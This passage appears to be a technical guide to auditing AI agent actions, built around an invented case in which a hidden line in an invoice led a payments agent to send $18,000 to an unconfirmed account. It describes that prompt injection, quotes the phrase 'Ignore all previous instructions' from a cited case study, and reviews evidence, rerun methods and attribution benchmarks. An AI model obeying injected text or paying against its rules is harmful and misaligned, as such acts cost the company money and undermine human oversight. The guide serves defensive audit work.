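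The invoice company would save little money on storage by deleting text early. If the harness saves each item once, a 40-call task produces about 350 KB of text and 8 KB of records. At 1,000 such tasks a day, that is about 128 GB of text and 3 GB of records a year. A stronger reason to delete the text is that it contains personal and confidential data. The company could keep the small records for several years, delete the text of routine tasks after a few months, and keep the text behind payments and changes to bank details for as long as a bank, supplier or insurer could still bring a claim.

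## What an auditor can reconstruct from the records

In the worked invoice example, the payments agent sent $18,000 to the account printed on the invoice, although the supplier database gave a different one. The company kept its context records, the text of every item and its tool receipts. The insurer's auditor must establish what the agent read, where that text came from, whether it caused the payment, and whether the payment broke the company's rules. The auditor can answer most of these questions from the records, but needs an experiment to determine whether the text caused the payment.

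### Turning a promise into a claim that records can settle

The company has told its insurer that "a person confirms every new bank account". An auditor can't test that sentence as written, because it doesn't specify a period, a version of the payment rules, or the records that would show a confirmation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a practice from professional auditing, which is to settle these points before reading any evidence. For this case, the result might be:

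```
policy:         payment rules, version 7: an employee confirms a new
                account by phone before the first payment to it
actions:        the accounts agent's payments, 30 November to
                4 December 2026
records:        bank statement (written by the bank)
                approval log (written by the approval system)
                context records (written by the harness)
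decision rule:  one proven exception contradicts the claim; support
                requires every payment to be recorded and to comply;
                anything else is undecidable
```

By design, a single payment can contradict the claim even if half the other records are missing, while supporting the claim requires all the records. When the violation is a failure to act, such as not making a phone call, an auditor can establish it only if the log that should contain the confirmation is complete for the period. Otherwise, the call may have been made without being recorded.

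Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends documents by email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim that a person approves every external email. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

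An auditor can easily give a record too much credit because it exists and has a valid signature. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on 64 synthetic cases, using several methods of removing or confusing evidence, such as deleting the policy that applied. A rule that accepted any execution trace wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 75% of cases, and a rule that accepted any signed or hash-chained entry did so in 50%. A program that checked each property separately never made this mistake, but it averaged only 56% accuracy on the properties. Solozobov chose what to remove, so these rates don't measure how often real records fall short.

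### From the signatures to the payment rules

With the claim settled, the auditor can work through the records in this order:

1. **Verify the signatures.** The auditor checks the context record against the harness's public key, confirms that the log receipt belongs to that record, and compares the log with a digest held outside the company. A record that fails may still provide leads, but it shouldn't settle anything.
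2. **Check for gaps.** The auditor compares the bank statement with the context records in both directions. A payment without a record may have bypassed the recorder, and a record without a payment may be a failed call or a false entry.
3. **Rebuild the context.** The auditor reassembles the request from the six saved items and the template, and checks its digest. If it matches, the auditor can read what the harness sent, including the hidden line.
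4. **Follow each item to its origin.** The system prompt and skill lead to approved versions, and the bank details lead to a database entry and whoever last edited it. The invoice text leads to a file in the shared folder. The trail continues to an email only if the mail agent's records contain the same file's digest.
5. **Find other uses.** A search for the invoice text's digest finds exact copies. Because the harness shortened the text, another task may have used a longer version with a different digest, so the auditor should also search for the original file's digest and follow the lineage links from it.
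6. **Compare the action with the request and the policy.** The employee asked for the week's payments, and the payment rules require a phone call before the first payment to a new account. The approval log contains no such call.

Rebuilding the context also shows what the model didn't receive. One of Kainan and Hershman's audit queries checks whether an agent had received the context its task required. Here the payment rules were present, but the harness had cut off the part of the invoice that contained the supplier's warning.

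An auditor needs a comparison group to interpret patterns across many runs. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined a public collection of agent runs and found that responses from outside services carried the harmful text in 84.9% of successful attacks. But the collection's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks, so the figure doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous. Similarly, if every wrong payment followed an emailed invoice, the auditor should check how many correct payments also followed one.

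The final comparison needs care because outside documents are supposed to influence payments. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and a banking tool supplies her account number. The number determines where the money goes, but the user chose the recipient. If text from a tool redirects the money to Mallory, the user hasn't authorized the payment.

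Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases to test a score that some defenses use to detect attacks. The score measures how strongly outside text supports an action. In all 24 cases, moving a needed value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made the same authorized action look more like an attack. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than making the action unauthorized did. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the invoice's influence as evidence of the violation, which was paying a new account without the phone call.

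### Which records answer which questions

The table assumes that all four levels save the same fields and the full text, and that someone outside the company holds recent digests of the signed logs.

| Question | Ordinary logs | Signed logs | Signed logs with source attestations | These plus lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the harness send to the model? | Partly: the log may have changed | Yes, if the harness was honest | Yes, if the harness was honest | Yes, if the harness was honest |
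| Has anyone altered a record since? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a payment missing from the log? | Yes, with the bank statement | Yes, with the bank statement | Yes, with the bank statement | Yes, with the bank statement |
| Who supplied the invoice? | Partly: a file location | Partly: what the harness observed | Yes, if the supplier signed it | Yes, if the supplier signed it |
| Did an employee confirm the account? | Partly: an unprotected entry | Partly: the company's own account | Yes, if the approval system signed | Yes, if the approval system signed |
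| Which document led to a saved note? | No | No | No | Yes, for recorded links |
| Which other tasks used the invoice? | Partly: exact copies | Partly: exact copies | Partly: exact copies | Yes, for recorded links |
| Did the invoice cause the payment? | No | No | No | No |

Signatures matter most when the auditor has reason to distrust the company. An ordinary log with the full text would be more useful to the company's own security team than a signed log with only digests, because the team could read the hidden line. Lineage matters most after someone has found a bad document and everything it reached must be found urgently.

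### Presence, influence and support

An auditor cannot answer the last question at any level in the table. In their June 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced its outcome, and what evidence supports that outcome. The context record shows that the invoice was present, but the invoice's influence depends on what the agent would have done without it. An auditor has to judge from the content of the evidence whether it supported the payment, and in this case the supplier database supported paying the old account.

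These three can differ. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A genuine contract could also support a payment that the agent would have made without reading the contract.

The survey also classifies links by how they got into the record. Software can log that a model received an item, but someone has to infer whether an action depended on it. The survey calls a reason the agent gives for its own action "declared" and ranks this as the weakest origin.

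An auditor can treat a model's explanation as a lead to test, but not as proof of cause. If the auditor asks the model why it paid that account, the model generates the answer in a new call, after the payment. Reasoning that the model wrote before the payment may also cite a passage the model didn't use or omit one that it did. *AttnTrace* tested this by asking a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to cite the passages behind answers that an attacker had manipulated. Only 21% to 25% of the cited passages contained the attacker's instruction. Larger models may do better, but their explanations still need testing.

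An auditor also cannot assume that the model ignored text because its source was untrusted. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models 450 tasks in which only the authority of a statement's source changed. The trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions in only 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% where it supported that evidence.

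### Running the payment again without the invoice

To test influence, the auditor can restore the saved context and repeat the call with a simulated payment tool. In an invented test, the agent pays the wrong account in 18 of 20 reruns with the invoice and in 1 of 20 without it. The difference is

18/20 − 1/20 = 85 percentage points,

with a 95% interval of about 58 to 93 points. If the invoice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 17 million such tests.

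This is strong evidence that the invoice greatly increased the chance of the wrong payment under the test's conditions. One wrong payment occurred without the invoice, so something else can occasionally cause the same error. The invoice was very probably necessary for the original payment, but reruns can't prove that about a single past call.

Removing the whole invoice is also a blunt test, because the agent may then have nothing to pay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four more precise kinds of edit, which the auditor could adapt:

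| Edit | In the invoice case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the history | Keep the invoice but delete the hidden line | Whether the line mattered, and not just the invoice |
| Use a placebo | Replace the line with neutral text of the same length | Whether the effect came from the line's meaning |
| Change the source | Present the same words as the employee's | Whether the apparent source mattered |
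| Insert an error | Add the line to another supplier's clean invoice | Whether the line has the same effect elsewhere |

The auditor has to use the same model version. If the provider has retired it, a rerun on its successor only shows how a different model treats the invoice. The test also needs many reruns, because the same model's answers vary. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that a hosted model's answers can vary even with randomness set to zero, because the way servers group requests affects the arithmetic.

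Restoring the original conditions is difficult because a saved state can omit something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and continued from each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. Five copies restored from each saved state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed the differences.

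Agreement among reruns therefore doesn't show that they match the original run. The auditor should first rerun the unedited context and compare the result with the recorded action. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the final result was the same every time because the program retried failed tools. It's therefore unclear how often such differences would change a real agent's decision.

Tools may also return different results in a rerun. The supplier database, for example, may now contain a corrected account, so reruns should use the saved tool outputs. If the agent makes a call that it didn't make originally, there is no saved output to return. Shah's program avoids this problem by using only simulated tools. Removing an input from one call also doesn't undo its earlier effects. If the mail agent had already copied the new account into the database, removing the invoice from the payment call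 might change nothing, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the invoice had no influence. The test would have to start before the mail agent copied the account.

Testing one item at a time can fail when items interact. Suppose the context contains both the invoice and a saved note about the new account. The table shows two possible sets of results, as the share of reruns with a wrong payment:

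| Items present | If both are needed | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Invoice only | 5% | 90% |
| Note only | 5% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

If both are needed, removing either one lowers the rate by 85 points, so each seems fully responsible. If either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. With v for the rate of wrong payments, the invoice's share is

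½ · [v(invoice) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(note)] = 42.5 points

in both situations, and the note's share is the same. That is a fair division of responsibility, but it hides which situation the auditor is in, so the report should include all four rates.

The number of combinations doubles with each suspect item. Ten items have 1,024 combinations, and rerunning each combination 20 times would take 20,480 calls, so Shah's program tests only a sample of them. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, it gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah has validated it only on artificial examples like this one.

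### How often automated methods find the right item

Because reruns take a lot of compute, the auditor first needs a short list of suspect items. *AttnTrace* comes closest to the problem of finding one bad item in a long context. It tested documents that averaged 10,600 to 18,400 words, each with an instruction inserted five times, and returned the five most suspicious 100-word passages. Between 96% and 99% of the returned passages contained the instruction, and the method found 78% to 85% of all such passages. Removing one passage at a time gave correct choices only 17% to 21% of the time, probably because the other copies still had their effect.

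Locating a malicious passage doesn't always reveal who planted it. *PromptLocate* (2025) used a similar search to find users who had posted contaminated product reviews, which is possible because each review belongs to one account. A file in a shared folder may not be tied to one account. Published examples also tend to involve obvious attacks. In a case study in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), the method traced a data leak to an email and then to a sentence that began "Ignore all previous instructions". A line that calls new bank details "approved" may be harder to find.

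The most relevant benchmark for auditors comes from Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. It contains 1,396 questions about actions in simulated agent runs, each with one labeled source. Liu and colleagues compared their system, which combines several small models, with general-purpose models that read the whole run. On the 1,041 questions reserved for testing, their system found the source for 64.5%, and the best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found it for 60.4%. The averages hide large differences between types of question:

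| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in the action come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Newer models might score higher. The second row matters most for the invoice, because the auditor wants to know where the account number came from. In 73% of the system's errors on such questions, it chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. Searching the saved items for the exact number and sorting the matches by time would avoid much of this problem. Reviewers also questioned 17.6% of the labels because another source was plausible, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

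A failure is much easier to trace when the records include what the model received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the responsible component and the decisive step. With complete records and the correct answer to the task, an automated investigator identified the component in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs to each step, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3%.

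The experts sometimes disagreed. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Developers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark called Who&When Pro, whose developers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The cause of each failure is known, although inserted errors may differ from natural ones.

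More recent methods are only somewhat better. *BLADE* (2026) identified the decisive step in 57.6% of cases across five sets of failures, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative. An auditor can use such a method to decide what to test first, but shouldn't blame a document or a supplier based on its answer alone.

### The minimum evidence to request

For a disputed payment, the auditor should request at least:

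- the claim under review, with the version of the policy in force and the period it covers
- the context records for the whole task, with the saved text, the templates, and any salts needed to check the digests
- the public keys, the log receipts, and a digest of the log from someone outside the company
- the original email or file, and the receipts for every tool result in the context
- the lineage of any summary or memory, with observed links separate from inferred ones
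- the bank statement, and the model provider's usage statement for the same period
- the approval log, with evidence that it is complete
- the exact model, settings and tool versions
- for any claim about cause, the results of every rerun, the edits made, and the unedited reruns for comparison

If an item on the list is missing, the auditor should name it and mark the questions that depend on it as undecidable. If the company still has access to the same model version, the reruns should start before the rest of the audit, because the provider may retire that version while the auditor is collecting documents.
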